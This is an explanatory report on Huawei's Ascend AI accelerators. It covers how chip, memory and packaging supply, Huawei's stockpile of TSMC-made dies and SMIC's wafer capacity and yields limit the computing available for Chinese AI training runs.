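# Huawei Ascend production and roadmap as a limit on Chinese training compute

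## What an AI accelerator is made of and how chip output limits a training run

Ascend is Huawei's line of artificial intelligence accelerators, processors that carry out many thousands of a neural network's multiplications and additions at a time. Developers use accelerators to train models, which means passing large amounts of data through a network and adjusting its parameters step by step, and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. The fastest accelerators on general sale come from the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Chinese developers therefore rely partly on Chinese firms, the largest of which is Huawei, and the number of accelerators these firms can make limits how much computing a Chinese training run can use.

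Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips to other firms' designs, made it on a 7-nanometre process (a generation of chipmaking, where smaller numbers generally mean denser circuits). In 2020 the US Commerce Department barred foreign factories from making Huawei's chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found from technical documents that Huawei then needed at least two years to redesign the chip for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The redesigned chip was the Ascend 910B. The 910C became Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, and the Ascend 950 series followed in 2026.

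### From wafer to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator sold as a single chip is usually several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to it, holds the model's parameters and intermediate results, and feeds them to the logic die, whose arithmetic units sit idle if the memory is too slow. HBM is made of ordinary memory dies stacked to fit a lot of data into a small footprint. Both parts rest on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that contains only dense copper wiring. Its thousands of short parallel lines move data far faster than a circuit board could.

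A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power. To get more speed than one die can provide, designers can place two or more side by side on the interposer. A package may also hold smaller dies that move data in and out of it. The first Ascend 910 had one compute die, one input-output die, four memory stacks and two blank dies that evened out the package.

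Production starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. The factory prints circuits onto it layer by layer, and the finished wafer is tested and cut into dies. CSET calculates that one wafer has room for 120 compute dies of the original Ascend 910, each 31.25 by 14.6 mm. Defects ruin some of them, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one.

The memory is made separately by a memory maker, which fabricates its own wafers, etches vertical channels through them, fills the channels with copper, grinds the wafers down to tens of microns, and then stacks and bonds the dies. An assembly company then packages the parts by mounting the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer and connecting them. A failure at this step wastes the most, because good logic and good memory are lost with the package. For Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI assumes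 that 80 per cent of packages worked. It also allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator, so a memory wafer started after July adds nothing to that year's output.

### The smallest of three numbers

An accelerator needs all of its parts, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For a given design, yearly output therefore cannot exceed

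accelerators = the smallest of (D ÷ d, M ÷ m, P)

where D is the number of working logic dies, d the number that each accelerator uses, M the supply of memory, m the memory that each accelerator uses, and P the number of accelerators that the packaging lines can assemble.

The Ascend 950DT, for example, uses two logic dies and four HBM stacks. Suppose that in some year (the numbers are invented) Huawei has 2 million working dies, 1 million stacks, and enough packaging lines to assemble 400,000 units. The dies are enough for 1 million accelerators but the stacks for only 250,000, so Huawei can make at most 250,000, or 200,000 if a fifth of the packages fail. More dies would not raise output, but another million stacks would raise the limit to 400,000, the most the packaging lines can assemble.

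The formula has to be applied separately to each combination of chip and memory, and the results added, because memory that fits one chip may not fit another. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is largely older 16 GB stacks, which fit the 910C but not the 950DT, whose smaller version needs four 24 GB stacks. Huawei can make more chips from the same stacks by putting less memory on each one, but those chips need more logic per unit of memory, so the shortage may move to SMIC's wafers.

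Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will limit Huawei's chip output more than logic or packaging in 2026, and assumes in its model that this will remain true through 2028. It says that if logic or packaging runs short first, its figures for chip output using Chinese-made memory still hold as upper bounds.

Production figures also differ in whether they count dies or accelerators. Each 910C contains two logic dies, so a report of 1 million 910C dies and a report of 500,000 910C accelerators may describe the same output. Nvidia has used both conventions for one of its Rubin systems, which it announced as "NVL144", counting dies, and later renamed "NVL72", counting packages.

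### Number formats and rated speed

Chipmakers rate an accelerator in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. A petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is 10¹⁵ FLOPS, or 1,000 teraFLOPS (TFLOPS). The rating depends on how many bits each number takes up, which is 16 in the FP16 format, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in FP16, 70 GB in FP8 and 35 GB in FP4. A chip's rated speed roughly doubles at each step down, if its circuits support the format.

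CSET calculates the 910B's performance rating by multiplying 8,704 operations per clock cycle per core by the number of active cores and the clock speed. A version with 20 active cores at 1.8 GHz comes to 313 TFLOPS. This is a theoretical maximum, and what it counts can change between generations. Huawei counted only the matrix units when it rated the original 910, but added the smaller vector units for the 910B. CSET attributes 20 TFLOPS of the 910B's 80 TFLOPS improvement over the 910 to this change.

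The 910B figures in the table below combine CSET's specifications with a die measurement from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The 910C's speed and memory come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and the die areas of the 910C and 950 come from Epoch AI. The 950's speeds come from Huawei's white paper, as reported by Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware. The table gives the fastest version of each chip.

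| Accelerator | Logic dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP4 (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 × 666 mm² | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 400 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Ascend 910C | 2 × about 665 mm² | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 800 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 × about 400 mm² | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 486 | 919 | 1,784 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 × about 400 mm² | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 |

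Huawei's documents first gave the 910C 50 cores and later only 24, but the company's statements since then fit the higher figure. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Huawei executive Eric Xu said that a system of 384 910Cs delivers up to 300 PFLOPS, which is about 780 TFLOPS per chip. CSET had noticed the change in core count and concluded that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of the 910B.

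The 950PR and 950DT share the same logic die and differ mainly in memory. Xu presented the PR for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage of inference when a model reads its prompt, and the DT for training and for decode, when the model writes its answer. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched from memory, so slow memory limits it less. Huawei describes the PR's memory as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and more plentiful memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic for HBM. Because Huawei presented the DT as the training chip, a count of 950s that doesn't separate the two variants is a poor measure of training capacity.

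Huawei sells 950s with 36, 32 or 28 active cores, but its current product listings don't use the fastest version. According to Huawei's specifications, an Atlas 950 cabinet with 64 DTs delivers 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8, or 919 TFLOPS per chip, which is the speed of the 32-core version. The Atlas 650E server, with eight DTs, delivers 6.43 PFLOPS, or 804 TFLOPS per chip, which is the speed of the 28-core version. Both products have 96 GB per chip instead of the 144 GB that Xu announced. The first card with the PR is a similar case, with 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and 112 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Multiplying a number of 950s by the headline 1 PFLOPS may therefore overstate the total by up to a quarter.

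### H100-equivalents

Counting 910Cs, 950s and Nvidia chips together requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's FP8 speed of 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOPS.

A 950 at the announced 1 PFLOPS counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents (1,000 ÷ 1,979). The 32-core version counts as 0.46 and the 28-core version as 0.41. The older 910C counts as 0.81 (800 ÷ 989), more than its successor, but it also has more logic, about 1,330 mm² against the 950's 800 mm². Each chip needs between 1,500 and 1,700 mm² of logic for one H100-equivalent, so the two provide nearly the same compute per square millimetre.

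The 910C uses about 158 GB of memory per H100-equivalent, compared with about 207 GB for a 32-core 950DT with 96 GB and about 276 GB for the full 144 GB version. The 950DT therefore provides less rated computing per gigabyte, which matters where memory is the scarce part, though it moves data much faster.

The 910C's score also assumes that both chips work in FP16, which favours the 910C. A developer who can train in FP8 gets 1,979 TFLOPS from an H100 but still only 800 from a 910C, or 0.40 of an H100.

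According to Epoch AI, H100-equivalents also leave out memory, the number of chips on one fast network, the shape of the workload, and software. The 950PR and 950DT score about the same even though the DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to fall short of its H100-equivalents because CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The unit is useful for comparing totals on paper but is a poor guide to how long a particular run would take.

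### From yearly output to the size of a run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, without the final S) that go into it:

FLOP = accelerators used × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of rated speed that the run achieves. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, one 950DT at 1 PFLOPS performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. Two chips at half the speed would perform as many operations if utilisation stayed the same. But utilisation tends to fall when slower chips replace faster ones, because more chips need more communication and their arithmetic units spend more time waiting for data from elsewhere in the cluster.

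The number of accelerators used in a training run is also much smaller than the number made. The stock of chips grows each year, but many companies share it, and much of it serves users instead of training models. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend units, half of them 950PRs, the variant with the slow memory. A developer can make up for a shortage of chips by training for more months, but competitors' models may overtake the result before it is ready.

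US export controls act on several links of this chain. They restrict the sale to China of Nvidia's best chips and of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and they bar the three big foreign memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling HBM there (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*). The resulting limit applies only to domestic supply. Chinese developers also import, smuggle or rent Nvidia chips abroad, and foreign parts increase the number of accelerators that Chinese firms can make. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM. While stockpiles and smuggled parts last, Chinese firms can therefore build more accelerators than an estimate based only on Chinese-made parts would suggest.

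## Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies

Huawei redesigned the Ascend 910B so that SMIC could make it, but many of the logic dies in 910Bs and 910Cs came from TSMC, which has been barred from supplying Huawei since September 2020. TSMC made them on orders from another Chinese company, Sophgo. Huawei stockpiled these dies and used them to keep production going while SMIC increased output.

### The Sophgo orders

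TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American equipment, so US export controls apply to them. The controls bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei and require it to get a US licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. But a contract chipmaker works from its customer's design and may not know whose product the die will end up in.

Sophgo is a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines, according to Chinascope's summary of a report by the broadcaster RFI. Sophgo ordered a chip from TSMC that matched the logic die of the 910B. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. Epoch AI gives the same figure, dates the purchases to 2024 and calls Sophgo a shell company.

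Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The evidence against this denial is mainly the match between the two designs. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also quotes an unnamed Taiwanese official who acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had reached Huawei.

The match came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die in a 910B. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October. By then TSMC had alerted the US Commerce Department to a possible attempt to evade export controls, according to press reports summarised in SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024). TSMC also stopped shipping to Sophgo.

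In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made at 7 nm or more advanced nodes (The Star, *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China*, 2024). In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei and announced the Foundry Rule, which limited advanced chip production to a list of approved companies. CSIS judged that the rule would probably shut out Chinese AI firms even if they used shell companies, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order dies for Huawei.

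TSMC also came under US investigation. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China, because it was designed for AI. The Reuters report, reprinted as Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), put the possible penalty at $1 billion or more. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the offending transactions, so $500 million in transactions could bring a $1 billion fine. When Reuters published its report in April 2025, the Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC, although some accounts describe the fine as already imposed.

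The department tightened the rules again in November 2026. Contract chipmakers can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026). TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers as a result.

### TSMC dies in the 910C

Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights later took apart multiple samples of the 910C and found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reported that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation. This is consistent with Huawei using up parts it bought before the United States restricted memory sales in December 2024.

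In a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent one, and that TSMC had since halted production and sales. If so, the TSMC dies in these 910Cs came from Huawei's stockpile and are not evidence of new deliveries.

Teardowns also make it likely that most Ascends produced by April 2025 had TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues wrote that month that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. If half of all Ascends had used SMIC dies, five chips picked at random would all have had TSMC dies only about 3 per cent of the time. But the investigators probably took whatever chips they could get, and several may have come from the same batch, so the teardowns are a poor guide to SMIC's exact share.

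### How many dies Huawei obtained

The lowest public estimate comes from government officials, who told CSIS in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. In April Heim told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. Eight days later Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million, and in September SemiAnalysis raised it slightly to "more than 2.9M" in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The officials' figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the others. Heim and SemiAnalysis may have used the same information, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

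The $500 million is only a loose check on the figure of 2.9 million dies. CSIS estimates that a 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size. If every die worked, 2.9 million of them would take about 36,000 wafers, at an average price of $13,800. If 70 per cent worked, they would take about 52,000 wafers at $9,700 each. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so this calculation can show that the two figures are compatible but not that either is right.

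A stock of 2.9 million dies would also make far fewer than 2.9 million accelerators, because each 910B uses one die and each 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues calculated that it would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That assumes every chip survives packaging, but industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs did.

### How long the stock lasts

Another way to check the 2.9 million figure is to count the dies in the accelerators Huawei is thought to have made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, and that it has enough foreign memory left to make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. The die counts below are calculated from those figures, using Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80 per cent and assuming that TSMC made every die.

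| Chips | Finished accelerators | Dies in each | Dies used at 80% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, late 2024 and 2025 | 300,000 | 1 | 375,000 |
| 910C, late 2024 and 2025 | 610,000 | 2 | 1,525,000 |
| 910C, 2026 | 430,000 | 2 | 1,075,000 |
| Total | 1,340,000 | | 2,975,000 |

The total is within 3 per cent of SemiAnalysis's 2.9 million, even though Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is based on memory supply rather than die supply. By these estimates, Huawei entered 2026 with about 1 million TSMC dies, enough for 400,000 910Cs, and enough memory for 430,000, so both stocks would run out at about the same time.

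The close match is partly luck, because the number of dies needed depends on packaging losses. The same accelerators would need only 2.4 million dies with no losses, and 3.2 million at the 75 per cent yield reported to CSIS. If the stock was only 2 million, Huawei had almost used it up by the end of 2025 and would need SMIC dies for nearly all of its 910Cs in 2026.

The table leaves out the 910Bs that Huawei built before late 2024. Every 100,000 of those with TSMC dies would have used another 125,000 from the stock. The table also doesn't account for the SMIC dies in some of the accelerators it lists. Every 100,000 910Cs built with SMIC dies would have saved 250,000 TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues include both kinds of accelerator in their shipment figures.

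The stock may also have grown after October 2024. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour, which they said they could not verify, that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company. In September Patel and colleagues said they believed Huawei was using shell companies to have network switches and data-centre processors made at TSMC. Those parts would not add to the stock of Ascend dies, but making them at TSMC would free SMIC capacity to make more Ascend dies.

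In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would run out of TSMC-made dies within nine months, or by about June 2026. Epoch AI models the stock as used up during 2026. The September forecast is hard to reconcile with another in the same report, that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, more than Huawei needed for the 805,000 Ascends the report expected it to ship that year. With that many SMIC dies available, Huawei would have had little reason to finish the TSMC stock by mid-2026.

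Later evidence fits the forecasts but doesn't confirm them. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C was no longer available, as would happen if the die stock had run out. But strong demand or a memory shortage could also explain this, and if memory ran out first, Huawei may still have TSMC dies it cannot use.

Huawei has also moved production to the 950PR, which SMIC makes and Chinese technology companies now buy first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The 950 uses a different, smaller die, so leftover TSMC dies cannot be used to make it.

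### Stockpiled output and sustainable output

A stockpile raises output only while it lasts. In a hypothetical example, SMIC supplies enough dies for 300,000 accelerators a year, and Huawei uses its stockpile to make another 500,000 in one year, for a total of 800,000. Once the stockpile is gone, output falls to 300,000, and doubling SMIC's supply would bring it back only to 600,000. A forecast that treated the 800,000 as Chinese manufacturing capacity would have wrongly predicted growth.

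Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs in 2026, or 29 per cent of Huawei's units that year. Each counts as 0.81 H100-equivalents, more than a 950, so together they make up about 350,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate, or 40 per cent. These chips depend on stocks of foreign memory as well as TSMC dies, and whatever goes into them can't be used in later chips.

By the same measure, 2.9 million dies at an 80 per cent packaging yield come to about 940,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The logic dies came from about $500 million of wafers bought through one intermediary.

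The effect of running out of TSMC dies depends on how many dies SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that logic dies would no longer limit Ascend production. If they were right, SMIC can replace the TSMC dies, and running out of foreign memory would hurt Huawei more. If SMIC's output is lower than they expected, Huawei would run short of dies and memory at about the same time.

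A training run in 2027 can still use 910Cs that Huawei built in 2025. But to keep making 910Cs at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would need SMIC to supply about 1.1 million working dies a year, each about 665 mm².

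## SMIC's wafer capacity and yields

Once Huawei uses up its stock of TSMC-made logic dies, its supply will depend on how many wafers SMIC starts each month on its advanced lines and how many working dies each wafer yields. Neither company publishes these numbers. SMIC lacks the lithography machines that TSMC uses for its newest processes, which lowers its yields and slows production.

### Printing 7 nm chips with older machines

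A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The wavelength of the light sets how fine the pattern can be:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and are called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.27, they can print lines about 77 nm apart in one exposure, but the densest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats roughly every 40 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print that wiring in one exposure.

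SMIC has no EUV machines, so it splits the pattern of a fine layer across several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film, recoats the wafer, and then prints and etches the missing lines in the gaps. For the finest features, it prints one set of lines, deposits material on both sides of each, and removes the original, which leaves two lines for every one printed. TSMC also used multipatterning to make its first 7 nm chips. Patel and colleagues describe ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion machine, as fully capable of 7 nm logic and probably of finer processes, if the manufacturer accepts low throughput and yield.

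Every extra exposure takes machine time and requires more coating, etching and cleaning, any of which can leave a defect. The exposures must also line up to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires touch. Industry insiders put the yield from this approach at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (December 2026). At half the yield, each working die uses twice as much wafer area.

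The process is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Some of that time could be waiting for memory or a packaging slot. If the estimate is right, a wafer started after April adds nothing to that year's Ascend output, and a production line that opens in December 2026 delivers its first accelerators in August 2027. Engineers also wait longer to learn whether a process change has improved the yield.

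SMIC calls its successive processes N+2, N+3 and N+4. According to Epoch AI, it makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, which packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited in TrendForce's *Huawei's Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025), compared N+3's claimed density to that of TSMC's 6 nm process. In July, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, found further gains in density but a large gap in energy efficiency.

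Analysts disagree about how much further SMIC can shrink its transistors. Epoch AI expects N+4 to be about 20 per cent denser than N+3 but to require even more exposures. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Either way, most of any increase in SMIC's output would have to come from more wafers and better yields.

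### Controls on lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and the main maker of immersion DUV machines. The Dutch government has barred EUV sales to China since 2019 and extended the ban to the top DUV models in 2023. The ban did not cover the NXT:1980, and Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that ASML could still ship it to China, including to certain SMIC facilities.

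Chinese chipmakers bought as many of the permitted DUV machines as they could. They spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview about chip controls, says China imported roughly 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type. Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to at least 340, according to one estimate quoted in Hindustan Times. The import and stock figures are consistent, since two years of imports at that rate would add about 180 machines to a base of fewer than 170.

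Most of these machines make memory or older types of chip, but advanced logic needs relatively few. If one machine can expose 4,000 wafers a day and each 7 nm wafer needs 35 immersion exposures (both round-number assumptions), one machine could support about 3,400 wafer starts a month, and 100,000 starts a month would need about 30 machines. On these assumptions, the number of scanners already in China wouldn't limit 7 nm output for several years, although SMIC may not own enough of them and other tools could run short first.

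SMIC has also benefited from gaps between the US controls and those of allied countries. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US restrictions about six months late or not at all. Chinese firms used the delay to order years' worth of equipment, and some Japanese suppliers came to earn well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China. Neither country had matching controls on re-exports, so restricted tools could also reach China through a third country.

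Chinese toolmakers are replacing some of the foreign equipment. Bernstein estimates that they account for more than a quarter of the country's tool purchases in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2021. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese lithography company, exhibited a model of a new dry machine, which prints coarser lines than an immersion machine because it has no water film. The company said, in a statement carried by the state-owned newspaper Global Times, that several units had worked on production lines for long periods and processed more than 10 million wafers in total. A dry machine can print a chip's coarser layers and free immersion machines for the fine ones, but it can't replace them. Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese EUV machine before 2030.

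The controls could tighten further under the MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026 that would press allies to stop ASML from selling most DUV machines to China and from servicing those already there. In early December Congress was still deciding whether to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch government has rejected it. A sales ban would act slowly because Chinese firms have stockpiled machines, but losing ASML's servicing would degrade yields within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Critics of the bill argue that Chinese firms could learn to maintain or copy the machines by taking them apart and hiring ASML's local staff.

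### Estimates of wafer capacity

The public estimates of advanced capacity count different things, and some of the difference between them comes from the definitions.

| Estimate | What it counts | Starting level | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, wafer starts per month | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
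| Nikkei, February 2026 | China's output at the 7 nm and 5 nm level, wafers per month | Under 20,000 | 100,000 within one to two years |
| Tom's Hardware, 2026 | Combined capacity at 22 nm and below, wafer starts per month | 30,000–50,000 in 2025 | 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

The Nikkei figures come from unnamed sources and describe a government or industry aim, not a forecast. Other outlets repeated them with small differences. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* and other coverage give the 2030 target as 500,000 wafers a month, while KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives it as 500,000 on top of the earlier 100,000.

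The starting levels are harder to reconcile. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's output alone at more than twice what Nikkei's sources gave for the whole country two months later. Idle machines could explain a gap between capacity and output, but *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The advanced lines may be less busy than the average, or one of the estimates may be wrong. The range for 22 nm and below favours a figure under 45,000, because it includes 14 nm and other processes as well as 7 nm.

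SMIC's capacity across all processes reached 1.06 million wafers a month in 2025, up by 111,000, according to TrendForce. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that SMIC had added about 50,000 wafers of 300 mm a month in 2025 and would add another 40,000 by the end of 2026 (MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026), which relays a Reuters report). The two figures for 2025 agree if TrendForce is counting 200 mm wafers, which have less than half the area. In that case, SMIC's total capacity is about 470,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, and 45,000 advanced starts would be about a tenth of it.

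By this measure, the 15,000 advanced wafer starts that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to add in 2026 would take up a plausible share of its planned expansion, just over a third. If SMIC keeps expanding at its recent pace, the national aim of 80,000 more within two years would take up all of its new capacity. Other factories would therefore have to contribute. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) names the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei.

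Huawei has been building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Its toolmaking company, SiCarrier, copies foreign machines and raised $2.8 billion. In September 2025 SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, but Patel and colleagues cited reports that the factories they attribute to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two dedicated plants whose ownership is unclear. Once fully operational, they could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now.

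Little evidence suggests that these plants were making many 7 nm chips by late 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware still called SMIC China's only foundry at that level, though plants that make chips only for their owner may not count as foundries. In September, Huawei dropped its plans for full-scale Ascend sales abroad because it could not meet demand at home. *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026), a Russian news report, attributed the shortfall to SMIC's capacity. If Huawei's own plants had overtaken SMIC, Huawei would depend much less on SMIC to fill its orders.

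On 13 November 2026, SMIC co-CEO Zhao Haijun said that the supply chain for AI chips would stay tight through 2027 and that some of SMIC's equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). A machine ordered that month with a 24-month wait would arrive in November 2028 and, given an eight-month production cycle, could not contribute to a finished Ascend before mid-2029. Zhao added that the delays would not affect SMIC's 2026 expansion (UDN, *中芯國際聯合CEO趙海軍開金口 示警2027年半導體產能緊缺*).

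He also expected the severe capacity shortage to last until the middle or second half of 2028. By then the supply of AI-related memory might roughly match demand, while processors could remain scarce. These remarks are only indirect evidence about 7 nm, because the fast-growing orders he named were for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers.

### Good dies per wafer

The yield of a die depends on its area and on how many defects the process leaves on each square centimetre. Imagine a die divided into n tiny squares, with an average of area × density defects spread over them at random. Each square is clean with probability 1 − (area × density ÷ n), and the die works only if every square is clean. Multiplying the n probabilities together gives, as n becomes very large,

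yield = e^(−area × density)

Epoch AI estimates defect density from the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip that it assumes has a 70 per cent yield. Solving 0.70 = e^(−1.37 × density) gives about 0.26 defects per cm². At this density, a 665 mm² die, the size in the 910C, would have a yield of e^(−1.73), or 18 per cent. A 400 mm² die, the size in the 950, would have a yield of e^(−1.04), or 35 per cent.

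A smaller die also wastes less space at the edge of the wafer. A wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies, of which about 14 work, enough for 7 accelerators. It fits about 143 of the smaller dies, of which about 50 work, enough for 25 accelerators. The gain in computing power is smaller than the gain in accelerators because a 950 is slower than a 910C on paper. A wafer yields about 12 H100-equivalents with the 32-core 950, compared with just under 6 with the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies for this gain. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise discusses smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way for Huawei to work around its limited process.

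At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would process 240,000 wafers a year. With 50 good dies per wafer, that is about 12 million dies, enough for 6 million Ascend 950s before packaging losses, or 4.8 million at a packaging yield of 80 per cent. The same wafers would produce only about 1.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

The result depends heavily on the assumed yield. Industry insiders report a 40 per cent yield without specifying the die size. The table shows what that yield would mean for dies of three sizes, alongside Epoch AI's example.

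| Assumed yield | Defects per cm² | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Ascend 950s a year from 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for a 137 mm² phone die | 0.67 | 1 | 10 | 1.2 million |
| 70% for a 137 mm² phone die (Epoch AI) | 0.26 | 14 | 50 | 6.1 million |
| 40% for a 400 mm² die | 0.23 | 17 | 57 | 6.9 million |
| 40% for a 665 mm² die | 0.14 | 32 | 82 | 9.9 million |

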